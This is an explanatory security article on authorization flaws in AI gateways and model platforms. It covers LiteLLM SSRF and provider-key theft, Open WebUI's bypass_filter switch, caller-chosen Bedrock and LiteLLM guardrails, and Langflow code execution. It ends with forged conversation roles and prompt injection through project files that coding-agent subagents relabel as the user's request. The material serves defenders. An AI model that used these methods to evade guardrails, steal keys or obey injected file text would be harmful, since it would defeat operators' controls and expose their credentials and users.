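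The weak authentication was in the older chatbot, and the newer AI agents made it more dangerous because they let an impersonator do more. The researchers' description of the flaw as the most severe "AI-driven" vulnerability yet discovered, which ThaiCERT repeats, is therefore misleading.

In 2025, ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts and gave the update to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. The Hacker News (2026) lists the fixed versions as 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API and 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, the application that provides the agents. ServiceNow confirms the impersonation and the update in its record, but it doesn't describe the code change or mention the email address or the secret. Those details come from AppOmni's findings.

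LiteLLM had a less obvious identity flaw in a feature, off by default, that accepts signed login tokens from another system. To save time, the gateway stored the details of users it had recently identified and looked them up by the first 20 characters of their token. Those characters encode details such as the signing method, so tokens signed the same way share them. As Dholakia and Jaffer explain, an attacker could forge a token with the same first 20 characters and take over another user's session. The gateway now looks up users by a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the whole token.

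Some identity fields grant no access but still need protection. Requests to a model often include a `user` field, which providers use to trace abuse to a person. The client fills it in, so a caller can enter any name and avoid being traced. Since version 1.95.0, LiteLLM has had a setting, off by default, that operators can turn on to overwrite the field with a value derived from the caller's key.

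### A public app ID accepted as membership

Base44 is a "vibe coding" platform owned by the website company Wix. Customers describe an application in plain language, and a model writes the code. Base44 also hosts the finished applications and handles their logins. Companies have used it for internal chatbots and for tools that handle personnel data.

The security firm Wiz found three access settings for applications built on Base44. Two of them, including one with "private" in its name, let anyone sign up. The third admitted only invited people, who had to use their company's single sign-on. But Base44's servers also had an endpoint that let users register with an email address and password, whichever setting an application used. It required an `app_id` to identify the application and did not check whether that application accepted registrations.

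The `app_id` was a long string that looked random, but Base44 put it in each application's web address and in the path of a public file. Anyone who could see the login page could find it. Wiz's researchers used one to register for someone else's application, which was meant to admit people only through single sign-on. They entered the code that Base44 emailed them and could then log in.

Wiz calls this an authentication bypass, and it did let people avoid the company's login system. Base44 still verified that new users controlled the email addresses they gave, which is more than ServiceNow required, but it never verified that the company had invited them. An email code can't show that, and neither can an `app_id`, which only identifies the app.

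Base44 changed the server so that it checks an application's privacy settings before it allows anyone to register. Hiding the `app_id` would have been a poor fix, since browsers need it to load the application. Wiz tested the server change and found that outsiders could no longer join private applications. The fix protected every application on the platform at once, and customers did not have to do anything.

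Wiz confirmed the bypass on several companies' applications but gives no total. Wix said it found no evidence that an attacker had used the flaw against a customer. As with LiteLLM's stored roles, a check on new requests does not necessarily remove existing accounts. Wiz suggests that owners of private applications search their records for unusual visits and registrations from before the fix.

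## Fields that choose the model or switch off a check

Like Base44's `app_id`, a model's name is usually public. Providers list model names in their documentation and pricing, so Dana can easily replace "standard" in her request with the name of a model outside her plan. The service therefore has to check whether she may use that model.

Models can differ a lot in price. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model to developers in 2024, it charged almost four times as much for it as for the more widely used GPT-4o, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). If Dana pays a flat monthly fee and switches to a model like o1, the company pays the difference. Some models are also restricted to certain users. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to customers cleared by the US government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Within one organisation, administrators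 may reserve expensive models for certain teams.

In the shorthand allow(caller, action, resource, context), the model is the resource. Amazon Web Services (AWS) writes its access policies this way for Bedrock, its platform for calling models from several companies. The sample policy in AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers the action of invoking a model and uses a wildcard to apply to every standard model in the region. An administrator who wants to restrict models has to replace the wildcard.

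### Reaching a model by its name

For about two hours one Friday in 2024, ChatGPT users could reach what appeared to be the full version of o1 by changing a parameter in the web address. The Decoder shows that the parameter contained the model's name. At the time, OpenAI had officially released only the preview and mini versions to the public.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*, OpenAI said it had been preparing limited external access to o1 and "ran into an issue", which it had fixed. OpenAI did not confirm that users had reached the full model. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had connected o1 to the website for a small group of testers, and the server didn't check whether a caller was one of them.

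A user of OpenAI's developer forum described a smaller case in the thread *BUG*. The user had worked with an unreleased image model, `hazel-edit-6`, for two days by naming it in requests. Then the server began returning an error that the model did not exist. But when the user sent a name that really was invalid, the error message still listed `hazel-edit-6` among the supported values.

Another forum member guessed that the list included names meant for early testers. If so, validation accepted the name and a separate authorization check refused this caller, which is how the two should work. The refusal also hid the model's existence, as Open WebUI's "not found" error does for chats, but the validation message revealed it.

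A 2026 leak of Anthropic's Mythos model only partly fits this pattern. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies so those companies could strengthen their security before a wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing one unnamed person and documents, reports that a small online group gained access on the day of the announcement.

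The group guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. One member also had permission to use Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond an outside vendor's environment.

None of these accounts specifies what the "location" was. If it was a model name or something similar, the contractor's credential probably worked for more models than the job required, and a permission check for each model would have stopped the group. The fault could equally have been in how the vendor set up its own systems.

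### An internal switch in Open WebUI

Open WebUI lets administrators decide who may use each model. Before version 0.8.11, any logged-in user could bypass this restriction by setting the `bypass_filter` request parameter (CVE-2026-45365). Despite its name, the parameter did not affect content filters like the one Dana's `skip_filter` controls.

The developers had a good reason to let internal code skip the check. An administrator can build a custom model by adding standing instructions and documents to a base model. When someone asks the custom model a question, Open WebUI checks that they may use it, then calls the base model internally. The user may have no direct access to the base model, so if Open WebUI checked again, it could refuse a request it had already approved. GCVE's *GHSA-V6QF-75PR-P96M* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, explains that the internal code set `bypass_filter`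 to true for such calls.

Unfortunately, the function that received these internal calls also handled requests from outside. A function is a named block of code with a list of inputs. In a web program, a framework (ready-made code for routine work) receives each request, picks the function that handles it and fills in that function's inputs. Open WebUI uses a framework called FastAPI, which reads the function's opening line, its signature, to work out where each input should come from. For Dana's service, a simplified signature might be:

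```
answer(messages, user, skip_filter = false)
```

Suppose the developer has marked `messages` as coming from the request body and `user` as coming from the login check, but hasn't marked `skip_filter`. According to FastAPI's *Query Parameters*, an unmarked input that isn't part of the path automatically becomes a query parameter, one of the name-and-value pairs after the question mark in a web address. If the address doesn't include `skip_filter`, the function uses the default, here `false`. Otherwise, it uses the caller's value.

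Adding an input to the signature is enough to let network requests set it, even if the developer never writes code to accept it. It is as if a restaurant printed its order forms straight from the kitchen's list of options, including "staff meal, no charge".

FastAPI validates the value, treating "yes", "on" and "1" as true and returning an error for "maybe". It could confirm that `bypass_filter` was a valid boolean, but no code checked whether the caller was allowed to set it. Mass assignment starts from a similar convenience.

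With the switch on, an ordinary user could call any model configured on the server. Open WebUI made the call with the server's provider keys, so the operator paid for it.

To fix the flaw, the developers removed `bypass_filter` from the signatures of both affected functions, so FastAPI now ignores it as a query parameter. The code instead reads it from `request.state`, which the server keeps in memory for each request. Only code running inside the server can write there, so a client can't set the value through any part of the request. Internal calls still work, and the fix should hold as long as nobody later adds code that copies client data into `request.state`.

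Open WebUI has a separate setting that turns off model access control for a whole installation. This setting is deliberate and isn't a flaw, because only the people who run the server can change it.

### A second route to the same models

Operators who upgraded to Open WebUI 0.8.11 still couldn't rely on their model restrictions, because another endpoint, `/responses`, also forwarded requests to model providers. It checked only that the user had logged in, then forwarded the request with whatever model name it contained, whereas the main chat endpoint checked who owned the model, which groups the user belonged to and what access the administrator had granted. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44556* (2026) lists 0.9.0 as the first fixed version.

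The faulty endpoint never called the access check in the chat function, so this flaw didn't require a hidden switch to turn the check off. A developer could have read every line of the check and found nothing wrong.

The endpoint did not load the instructions and documents attached to custom models, so it did not directly expose them. But users could query a restricted model that the organisation had fine-tuned or hosted itself and use the answers to train a copy, according to Fluid Attacks' *Improper authorization control for web services In open-webui*, which reproduces the advisory.

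Snowflake, a data platform with built-in AI functions, had a similar gap. Administrators could set an allowlist of models or grant particular models to particular roles. Snowflake fully enforced these rules for general text completion and a few other functions. Until a 2026 update, it did not enforce them for a longer list of functions that included translation, transcription and summarising. Queries using those functions could succeed even if an administrator had barred the underlying model.

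Snowflake announced the correction as a change in behaviour and warned customers that some queries might start to fail. It told them to check which of the functions they used and add the necessary models to their allowlists beforehand. Adding a check late can break work that people built without it, which gives companies a reason to delay.

A single endpoint can have the same problem if it accepts model names in several fields, such as `model_list` and `fallbacks`, which were involved in CVE-2026-84377. A rule that checks only `model` would miss the others.

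### Two scores for nearly the same effect

OSV's *CVE-2026-45365* (2026) gives the `bypass_filter` flaw a CVSS severity score of 5.4 out of 10 (medium). The `/responses` flaw scored 7.1 (high), although both flaws let a logged-in user call any model.

The two records agree on how easy the attack is: it works over the network, is simple, and needs an ordinary account but no help from another person. They differ only on the harm. For flaws like these, version 3.1 of CVSS calculates the score as follows:

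impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

score = 6.42 × impact + 2.84, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (secrets exposed), integrity (data altered) and availability (service interrupted). Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The 2.84 reflects how easy the attack is.

| Flaw | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Impact | Score |
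|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bypass_filter` | Low | Low | None | 0.392 | 5.4 |
| `/responses` | Low | None | High | 0.657 | 7.1 |

Most of the gap between the scores comes from the availability ratings. According to the `/responses` advisory, an unauthorized user could send demanding requests to expensive models until the shared budget or rate limit ran out, cutting off everyone else. A user with `bypass_filter` could have done the same, yet its record lists no effect on availability. With the ratings from the `/responses` record, `bypass_filter` would also have scored 7.1. Cybersecurity Help's *Missing Authorization in Open WebUI* (2026) labels the `/responses` flaw "Low", even though it too rates the availability effect as high.

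The published CVSS score of 5.4 (medium) seems about right for a typical installation. The attacker needs an account, can't read other people's chats, and may already be able to exhaust a shared budget with permitted models. But CVSS doesn't separately rate financial loss or violations of company policy. Medium is too low if an organisation restricts a model because it was fine-tuned on confidential documents, or because a contract limits who may use it. Operators have to judge that themselves, since the published score can't account for it.

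### Safeguards that the caller selects

The developers of Open WebUI exposed their switch by accident, but other AI platforms deliberately let each request choose its own safeguards. On Bedrock, customers can define guardrails, such as filters for banned topics or personal information, and an application can name a guardrail in each request. Callers can bypass the guardrail unless the customer's access policy requires one, as the monitoring company Datadog warns in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*.

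A safeguard that the caller may omit works only if the caller chooses to include it. That can be enough when the caller is an application acting for a user. For example, if the company behind Dana's assistant runs it on Bedrock, the company's application calls Bedrock and adds the guardrail's identifier to every request. Dana only uses the application and can't remove the identifier, so the guardrail filters her messages as intended.

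But the company's security team may want the same guardrail on everything its developers build. A developer in a hurry could leave the field out, and so could anyone who had stolen the application's credential.

AWS first dealt with this through access policies. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes a policy condition that administrators can use to require a particular guardrail identifier. Bedrock rejects any request that specifies a different guardrail. The identifier is still a request field, but the caller can no longer choose its value freely.

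Since 2026, administrators have also been able to enforce a guardrail across all of an organisation's accounts. Bedrock applies this guardrail automatically, and callers can add others but can't remove it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) explains that Bedrock enforces all applicable guardrails together.

LiteLLM's route gate also combined two lists, but those were lists of permissions, so users could exploit that to gain access. Letting callers add to a list of restrictions is much safer because additions reduce their access.

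Even a mandatory guardrail can miss content if the caller chooses which text it checks. Bedrock lets callers mark parts of a prompt with tags, and the guardrail skips any text outside them. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, this reduces cost when much of the prompt is trusted material, such as the developer's own instructions. But a caller can also keep text away from the filter by leaving it outside the tags.

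AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a guide to the preview version, told administrators to prevent this by setting the tag option to "ignore". But the sample policy beside that advice set it to "honor", so anyone who copied it would still have had the problem.

AWS has since renamed the options. Under the default, "comprehensive", the guardrail checks everything. Administrators can choose "selective" instead, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends it only when they trust callers to tag the right content. The choice matters most for system prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, a selective guardrail skips a system prompt that has no tags, although it checks all of an untagged conversation.

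The same design choice arises in AI gateways. An older LiteLLM guide, *Quick Start*, shows a request that tries to switch off a named guardrail by setting it to `false`. The gateway rejects the request only because an administrator has withdrawn the team's permission to modify guardrails.

In the current version, administrators can mark a guardrail `default_on`. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, it then runs on every request, even if the caller names a different guardrail or sends an empty list. Administrators can also attach guardrails to particular keys. Without either setting, the gateway runs a guardrail only for callers who ask for it. Fiddler, which supplies one of these guardrails, tells customers that requests that don't name it will "bypass the guardrail entirely".

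LiteLLM also has pass-through endpoints, where guardrails are off unless an administrator enables them. As with the `/responses` problem, an administrator who has configured the main route may assume that the others follow the same rules, but in this case the documentation warns about the default.

An administrator's setting can also let callers avoid a check by changing an ordinary request field. LiteLLM normally applies a guardrail both to streamed answers, which arrive piece by piece, and to answers that arrive whole, but administrators can limit it to one kind. The caller chooses the kind in the request, so anyone can avoid a limited guardrail by requesting the other kind.

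On Bedrock, the model name can also determine whether a mandatory guardrail applies, because administrators can exempt particular models. AWS's sample policy exempts two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search and don't write answers. If an administrator exempted a model that does write answers, any caller with access to it could avoid the guardrail by naming it in the request. Administrators therefore need to consider who can use a model before they exempt it.

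## Fields that tell the server where to connect or what to run

Dana's `account_id` and `model` fields select resources the service already has, but her `api_base` field sets the address the gateway connects to. If the gateway accepts any address, she can make it contact machines she couldn't reach herself. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Many web applications can largely avoid SSRF by not fetching addresses that users supply. This is harder for an AI gateway, which is built to contact other servers for its callers. Escape, a security testing company, examined the LiteLLM gateway and found many places where the server might fetch an address supplied in a request, including connection tests, document uploads and tool registration.

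### Internal access and key theft

An unchecked address can turn the gateway into a confused deputy in two ways, and a fix for one may not prevent the other.

*Internal access.* Dana enters the address of a machine inside the company's network. Such machines often trust any request from within the network. On a rented cloud server, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service, which gives programs on that server temporary credentials for its cloud identity. If Dana sees the service's reply, she may be able to use those credentials to open the company's cloud storage or databases.

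Dana can steal the company's provider key by entering the address of a server she runs. The gateway sends the key to that server along with her question. She can then use the provider directly, at the company's expense and without the gateway's budgets or rules.

Blocking private addresses prevents internal access but not key theft, since Dana's server has a public address. The gateway could prevent the theft by removing the key from redirected requests, but that alone would still let it contact internal machines. LiteLLM had both problems, and its developer, BerriAI, worked on them in patches from 2024 to 2026.

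### A ban on two field names

In LiteLLM version 1.38.10, callers could include `api_base` in a request to `/chat/completions`, the main chat endpoint. OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) records that the gateway then sent the request, along with the operator's OpenAI key, to the domain it named.

BerriAI fixed this in version 1.44.8, which made the gateway refuse any request with a field named `api_base` or `base_url`. Operators could turn off this check with a setting if they wanted callers to supply their own provider address and key.

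The ban also had an exemption for requests that contained a provider key, according to the notes for LiteLLM's *v1.84.0*, the 2026 release that removed it. Callers who supplied a key could still use the gateway to reach internal systems.

This kind of ban is a denylist, which rejects listed field names and accepts all others. It protects the gateway only if the developers have listed every field that can carry an address and the check covers every place such a field can appear.

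### Addresses the ban did not see

In April 2026, Escape found that LiteLLM's ban met neither condition. A JSON request can contain fields inside other fields. In Dana's request, `role` is inside the top-level field `messages`, so a check of only top-level names would miss `role`.

LiteLLM's ban applied only to top-level field names, but several endpoints expected `api_base` inside a larger field called `litellm_params`. The check allowed `litellm_params`, and the endpoint then used the address inside it.

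Escape installed its own copy of LiteLLM and tried to make each candidate endpoint connect to a server that recorded incoming connections. Three endpoints did:

| Endpoint | Purpose | Where the address was | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/v1/rag/ingest` | Add a document for models to search | `file_url`, a name the ban did not include | Anyone with a key |
| `/search_tools/test_connection` | Test a search tool | Nested `api_base` | Administrators |
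| `/health/test_connection` | Test a model's settings | Nested `api_base` | Administrators |

The `file_url` flaw matters most because ordinary users could exploit it. Escape's test showed that the gateway would try to connect to any address, including private ones. Escape writes that on a cloud server the flaw would expose the machine's credentials, but the firm did not demonstrate this. Its test machine was not on AWS, so the attempt to contact the metadata service timed out. Escape also describes the flaw as "blind", meaning that the caller does not see what the server fetched.

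The model test at `/health/test_connection` revealed more, because it returned the other server's reply to the caller. Only administrators could use it, but administering a gateway is not supposed to give someone access to the cloud account it runs in.

Escape argues that the ban failed on the endpoint it was written for, which Escape identifies as the search tool test. The CVE record links to the same original report but gives the endpoint as `/chat/completions`. If the record is right, the ban worked on the reported endpoint but failed on others because BerriAI had written the check for one endpoint's requests and relied on it for requests with a different layout. BerriAI told Escape that it was already tracking the problem internally.

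### Secrets that the gateway filled in

Attackers had also noticed the nested field. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* analyses 2,721 requests that reached the firm's decoy LiteLLM servers from 21 network addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026:

| Endpoint | Requests | Where `api_base` pointed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/health/test_connection` | 2,704 | Servers that collect stolen keys | Key theft |
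| `/chat/completions` | 16 | The cloud metadata service (14) or the sender's own server (2) | Mostly internal access |
| `/model/new` | 1 | The gateway's own machine | Changing a stored model's address |

The attackers who stole keys relied on a LiteLLM feature that lets operators keep secret keys out of configuration files. Operators can instead write the name of an environment variable, a named value stored on the server, and the gateway looks up the value when it needs it.

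LiteLLM also looked up secrets by names that arrived in requests. An attacker could put the name of a secret in the key field and their own server's address in the address field, and the gateway would look up the secret and send it to that server. Searching the request for secrets would not have caught this, because the request contained only the secret's name.

Zenity Labs reproduced the theft in its lab on versions 1.74.0, 1.81.0 and 1.82.0. Version 1.83.14 rejected the same request because it no longer accepted references to environment variables there. DepScope, a database that copies official advisories, lists a related flaw in the same endpoint, which also looked up references to files on the server. BerriAI fixed that flaw in version 1.83.10.

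Since the model test was for administrators, the attack worked only on gateways that had no master key (the administrator's credential) or still used the example key from LiteLLM's documentation. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security firm Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten, or about 300, accepted a default master key or required no key, although some of them may have run versions that resisted this attack.

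The activity was probably less widespread than the total of 2,721 requests suggests. All 2,704 requests to the model test were labeled as coming from the same desktop browser, and each sending address appeared on only one day, typically with exactly 159 requests. Zenity Labs attributes them to one automated tool. The requests went to decoys, so the total counts attempts rather than thefts.

The sender of these requests was trying to get the master key, which is odd because on a gateway where the attack worked, that key would usually be missing or already known to the attacker. The sender may have been testing which gateways would respond, since the same method could fetch a provider key or any other secret stored as an environment variable.

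The single request to `/model/new` shows how an address can do lasting damage if the server stores it. The server would send the prompts of everyone who later used that model to the new address. In this case the address led back to the gateway's own machine, so sending prompts there would not have helped an attacker.

### Removing the key from redirected requests

In version 1.84.0, BerriAI added a different kind of protection. If a request changed the provider's address, the gateway removed the operator's credentials before forwarding it. In effect, it was trying to enforce this rule:

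send key k to address d only if the operator configured k for d

The rule protects against key theft better than a list of banned names does, because a caller who finds a way to redirect the request still doesn't get the key. The rule doesn't prevent internal access, so the release also checks addresses from callers when the operator has turned on URL validation.

BerriAI also added fields to the denylist, including those that set addresses for logging services, file storage and Slack notifications. The gateway might send data to these addresses, even though the fields don't choose a model provider.

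LiteLLM also changed how it recognises providers. It used to look for a provider's address anywhere in a URL, so `other.example/models.example` would count as `models.example` even though it leads to a server at `other.example`. LiteLLM now parses the URL and compares the host name and the beginning of the path.

### The same address in another form

These changes were not enough. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), published in September, reports that any user with a valid key could still redirect a request and receive the operator's provider credentials. The affected versions include 1.84.0. The gateway did have checks, but they missed several ways of supplying an address:

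| Form of the request | What the check missed |
|---|---|
| JSON with nested fields | Sensitive fields inside other fields |
| Values in the endpoint's path | Sensitive values outside the request body |
| Form data | Nested fields written with brackets |
| Less obvious fields | Connection settings under names it did not cover |

Form data is a flat list of names and values, so developers use brackets to represent nesting. For example, `contact[email]` means the `email` field inside `contact`. A check for the exact name `email` misses this field, but the program still uses its value if a later step unpacks the brackets.

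The less obvious fields included `fallbacks`, which lists backup models to try if the first fails, and `litellm_credential_name`, which refers to a stored credential. Neither name suggests a network address, so a developer reviewing the denylist could easily overlook them.

The gaps also undermined the rule about keys, because the gateway could remove the operator's key from a redirected request only if it detected the redirection. According to OSV's record, the gateway applied the caller's settings without clearing the stored key.

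BerriAI's patch extends the checks to the other forms. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377*, a machine-written summary that quotes lines from the patch, shows a new function that unpacks bracketed form fields and another that rejects caller-supplied destination URLs. The CVE record gives 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 as the fixed versions. HOL Guard, a vulnerability tracker, also lists fixes for the seven release lines in between, such as 1.92.2 for 1.92. None of its sources marked the flaw as exploited when it checked them in October.

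Unpacking every form before the check should work as long as the check and the rest of the program interpret requests identically, but that is hard to guarantee in a program with hundreds of endpoints. The alternative is to check just before the gateway opens a connection, when only one address and one key remain, however the caller wrote the request. But the code at that point may have no record of whether the address came from the caller or from the operator's settings, so the developers have to pass that information along.

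The severity scores are a poor guide to how the problem developed. The 2026 flaw involved more fields and more endpoints than the 2024 flaw, but it scored 6.5 out of 10 and the earlier one 7.5. Both records list a high loss of secrets and no other harm. For the 2026 flaw, the formula used above for Open WebUI gives 6.42 × 0.56 + 2.84 ≈ 6.44, which rounds up to 6.5. The 2024 flaw scores higher only because its score is based on attackers needing no account, which is true only if the gateway accepts requests without a key.

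More changes are likely, since LiteLLM announced further security fixes in late 2026 after a code review by the security firm Trail of Bits.

### Features that need an address from the user

LiteLLM can reject `api_base` from most callers because operators normally choose the provider. Other products have features whose purpose is to let users supply the address, so they have to accept it.

OpenAI lets people build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT for a particular task. In the Actions section, the builder enters the addresses of outside services that the custom GPT may use. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that in 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found that OpenAI did not properly validate these addresses. He made OpenAI's server contact the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and obtained an access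 token for the server's cloud identity.

The token could have given Krut access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The extent of that access depends on the permissions OpenAI had assigned to the token's identity. Krut said OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it quickly.

Removing a stored provider key would not have prevented this internal access. OpenAI had to keep accepting addresses from builders while preventing its servers from connecting to private ones. LibreChat, a program similar to ChatGPT that organisations can run themselves, had the same weakness in its Actions feature. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, version 0.8.1-rc2 did not by default restrict which services agents could contact, so agents could reach the installation's internal components.

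An address can also arrive in a field that seems to hold something else. Ollama is a program for running open models on one's own machine. Callers download a model by giving its name, which can include the server to download it from. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 3,832 download requests. Ten of these gave an internal address as the model's name, sometimes the address of a cloud metadata service. Another 17 contained external URLs, most of them apparently tests of whether the server would connect.

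These requests were a tiny share of the 290,887 sent to the decoys, most of which were only for information about the server or its models. But they show that attackers know a model name can tell a server where to connect. A service that checks whether Dana's plan includes the model she names would miss such requests unless it also requires the name to match a model it already offers.

### A tool preview that accepted commands

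Some fields tell the server to run a program. LiteLLM supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The tools are provided by a program called an MCP server. LiteLLM needs the MCP server's address if it runs on another machine, or a command to start it if it runs on the same machine as LiteLLM.

LiteLLM had two endpoints for previewing an MCP server before saving its configuration. According to the advisory reproduced in DepScope, both accepted a full configuration, including the command, and started the program to see whether it worked. Only administrators could use the endpoint for saving a configuration, but the preview endpoints required only a valid key, so any user could run commands on the machine that held the company's provider keys.

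Validating the command would not have been enough, because an administrator setting up a tool might send the same one. BerriAI fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7 by limiting the preview endpoints to administrators. The gateway has to start the program to preview it, so the command runs before anyone clicks "save". This is easy to overlook because a preview sounds harmless.

LiteLLM was responsible for deciding whose commands to pass to Anthropic's MCP software kit, which runs whatever command it receives. LiteLLM blames the kit in its announcement, but it fixed the flaw with a role check in its own code.

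Administrators can still have the gateway start MCP servers. LiteLLM restricts this to an allowlist of commands, but at least one of them can start other programs. Obsidian Security used this to run arbitrary commands on version 1.88.0 with a gateway administrator account, and calls it a trade-off rather than a bug. A gateway administrator therefore also controls the machine, which made the flaws that let users change their own role more serious.

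LiteLLM's `/prompts/test` endpoint, which lets users try out prompt templates, had a similar flaw. A template is text with gaps for the program to fill in, but LiteLLM's template language could also run code, and anyone with a valid key could submit a template. BerriAI fixed this by switching to a restricted version of the language that blocks the features the attack needed. It did not limit the endpoint to administrators, so other users could keep testing prompts.

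### Guardrails that run as code

LiteLLM administrators can write custom guardrails in Python, for example to block messages that contain an internal project name. The LiteLLM gateway runs this code on its own server, so whoever supplies it may be able to read the gateway's secrets. In the default installation, the code runs with the highest privileges inside its container (an isolated environment for a program).

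LiteLLM tried to confine the code, but CVE-2026-40217 covers failures in two places. The first was the page where administrators can test a guardrail before using it. LiteLLM searched the submitted text for forbidden expressions, but the security firm X41 D-Sec showed that code could pass this search and then alter itself while running, so the forbidden operation never appeared in the text. As with the nested `api_base`, the program acted on something the check had not examined.

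Obsidian Security found the other failure in the endpoints for saving guardrails, which did not search the text. LiteLLM gave the code a short list of approved functions, apparently assuming it could use no others. But Python also adds all its built-in functions, including ones that open files and load other software, unless the developer explicitly excludes them.

BerriAI's first patch, in version 1.82.0, made every endpoint that runs guardrail code check that the caller is an administrator. Until then, ordinary users could reach the saving endpoints through the `allowed_routes` flaw. The patch also removed the built-in functions. In version 1.83.10, BerriAI replaced the text search with RestrictedPython, a library that allows only a subset of Python.

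The role check is the more important of these changes because even a good sandbox (an environment that limits what code can do) may have flaws. But the check works only if the gateway can identify its administrators. According to one of the advisories on DepScope, a gateway without a master key could treat every caller as an administrator. Shriki also ran code through custom guardrails, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-59821. Shriki found the open gateways described above while investigating whether attackers could take over the machines behind them.

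Configuration fields can be just as powerful without containing any code. LiteLLM's `/config/update` endpoint once let anyone with a valid key change the gateway's configuration, including the path of its logo image. The server would then send whatever file was at that path to anyone who requested the logo.

### A public workflow that the caller could replace

Langflow is a tool for building AI agents and workflows. Users connect components into a "flow", and each component can contain Python code. The owner can make a flow public so that visitors can run it without logging in, for example as a demo or a website chatbot.

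To run a public flow, a visitor's client sent the flow's ID to the server, which confirmed that the flow was public and looked up its owner. But the endpoint also accepted an optional field, `data`, which could contain an entire flow definition. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) explains that if the visitor filled in this field, the server used the visitor's flow instead of the stored one and ran its code without a sandbox.

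The permission check correctly allowed visitors to run the stored flow, but it didn't cover the code in `data`. The server built the replacement under the identity of the public flow's owner, so this was also a confused deputy problem. Attackers needed the ID of a public flow, which was in the link the owner shared with visitors.

Attackers could exploit some installations even without an existing public flow. By default, Langflow gave any visitor an administrator's access token, which an attacker could use to create a public flow. If operators left that setting on, it was a larger problem than the `data` field because it let anyone act as an administrator.

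OSV's advisory *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) compares this flaw with an earlier one, CVE-2025-3248, in which an endpoint for checking users' code also ran it, without requiring a login. Langflow's developers fixed the earlier flaw by requiring a login. They couldn't do the same here because public flows are meant to work without one.

The advisory recommends removing `data` from the public endpoint, so that the server always loads the stored flow. Visitors don't need to send their own flows, and logged-in users have a separate endpoint for building them. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.9.0, and CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026.

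## Message roles, conversation history and sampling settings

Langflow's public endpoint should not have accepted a whole workflow from a visitor, but most model APIs are designed to accept a whole conversation from the client. A model keeps nothing between requests, so when Dana asks a second question, the request must also contain her first question and the model's answer. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion* API reference, the `messages` field holds the conversation so far.

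A false conversation history can pass every type check because it takes effect later, inside the model. Some numeric settings that adjust how the model picks its words can pass for the same reason.

### From roles to a single sequence

Dana's message had the role `user`, one of four main types:

| Role | Intended author |
|---|---|
| System or developer | The company that runs the application |
| User | The person asking |
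| Assistant | The model |
| Tool | A program the model called |

The client fills in all the messages, including the model's own earlier answers. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the messages then become one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), with special tokens marking each type of message. AI companies train their models to give system text the most weight and tool output the least, but no code enforces this ranking. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, identifies five boundaries between parties that don't trust each other in a hosted AI service. It singles out the boundary between roles as having no enforcement point in current models.

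Suppose Dana's company lets her client send the full history. She could add an assistant message promising her a free year, then ask the chatbot to confirm the offer. Validation passes because the role is valid and the content is text. Nothing in the token sequence shows that Dana wrote the promise. She could also add a false tool message showing a payment that never arrived.

Whether this bypasses authorization depends on who the caller is. A developer who calls a model provider directly is entitled to write every message, and often has good reason to, such as showing the model sample answers or shortening an old conversation. Dana is only a customer of such a developer. The developer's service calls the provider with the developer's key, so if it forwards her list unchanged, the provider can't distinguish a system message she wrote from one the developer wrote. The developer can prevent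 this by writing the system message on its own server, loading earlier turns from its database and taking only the new question from her.

Filtering a user's message list is riskier, because providers change what the list may contain. Anthropic's API has a separate field for system instructions, so a company could once assume that `messages` held nothing privileged. But Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe some newer models that also accept system messages inside the list. A service that sets the separate field itself but passes the user's list through could start letting users send system messages just by upgrading its model.

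### When a file's text becomes the user's request

He and colleagues studied a problem that arises even if nobody forges a role. They tested six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. Each combines a model with a harness, the program that runs the model's tools and assembles its input at each step. When an agent reads a project file, the harness labels the contents as tool output. But the agent may delegate part of its work to a subagent, which starts a new conversation with the task as a user message. If the task came from a file that an outsider wrote, the harness has now labeled the outsider's text as the user's.

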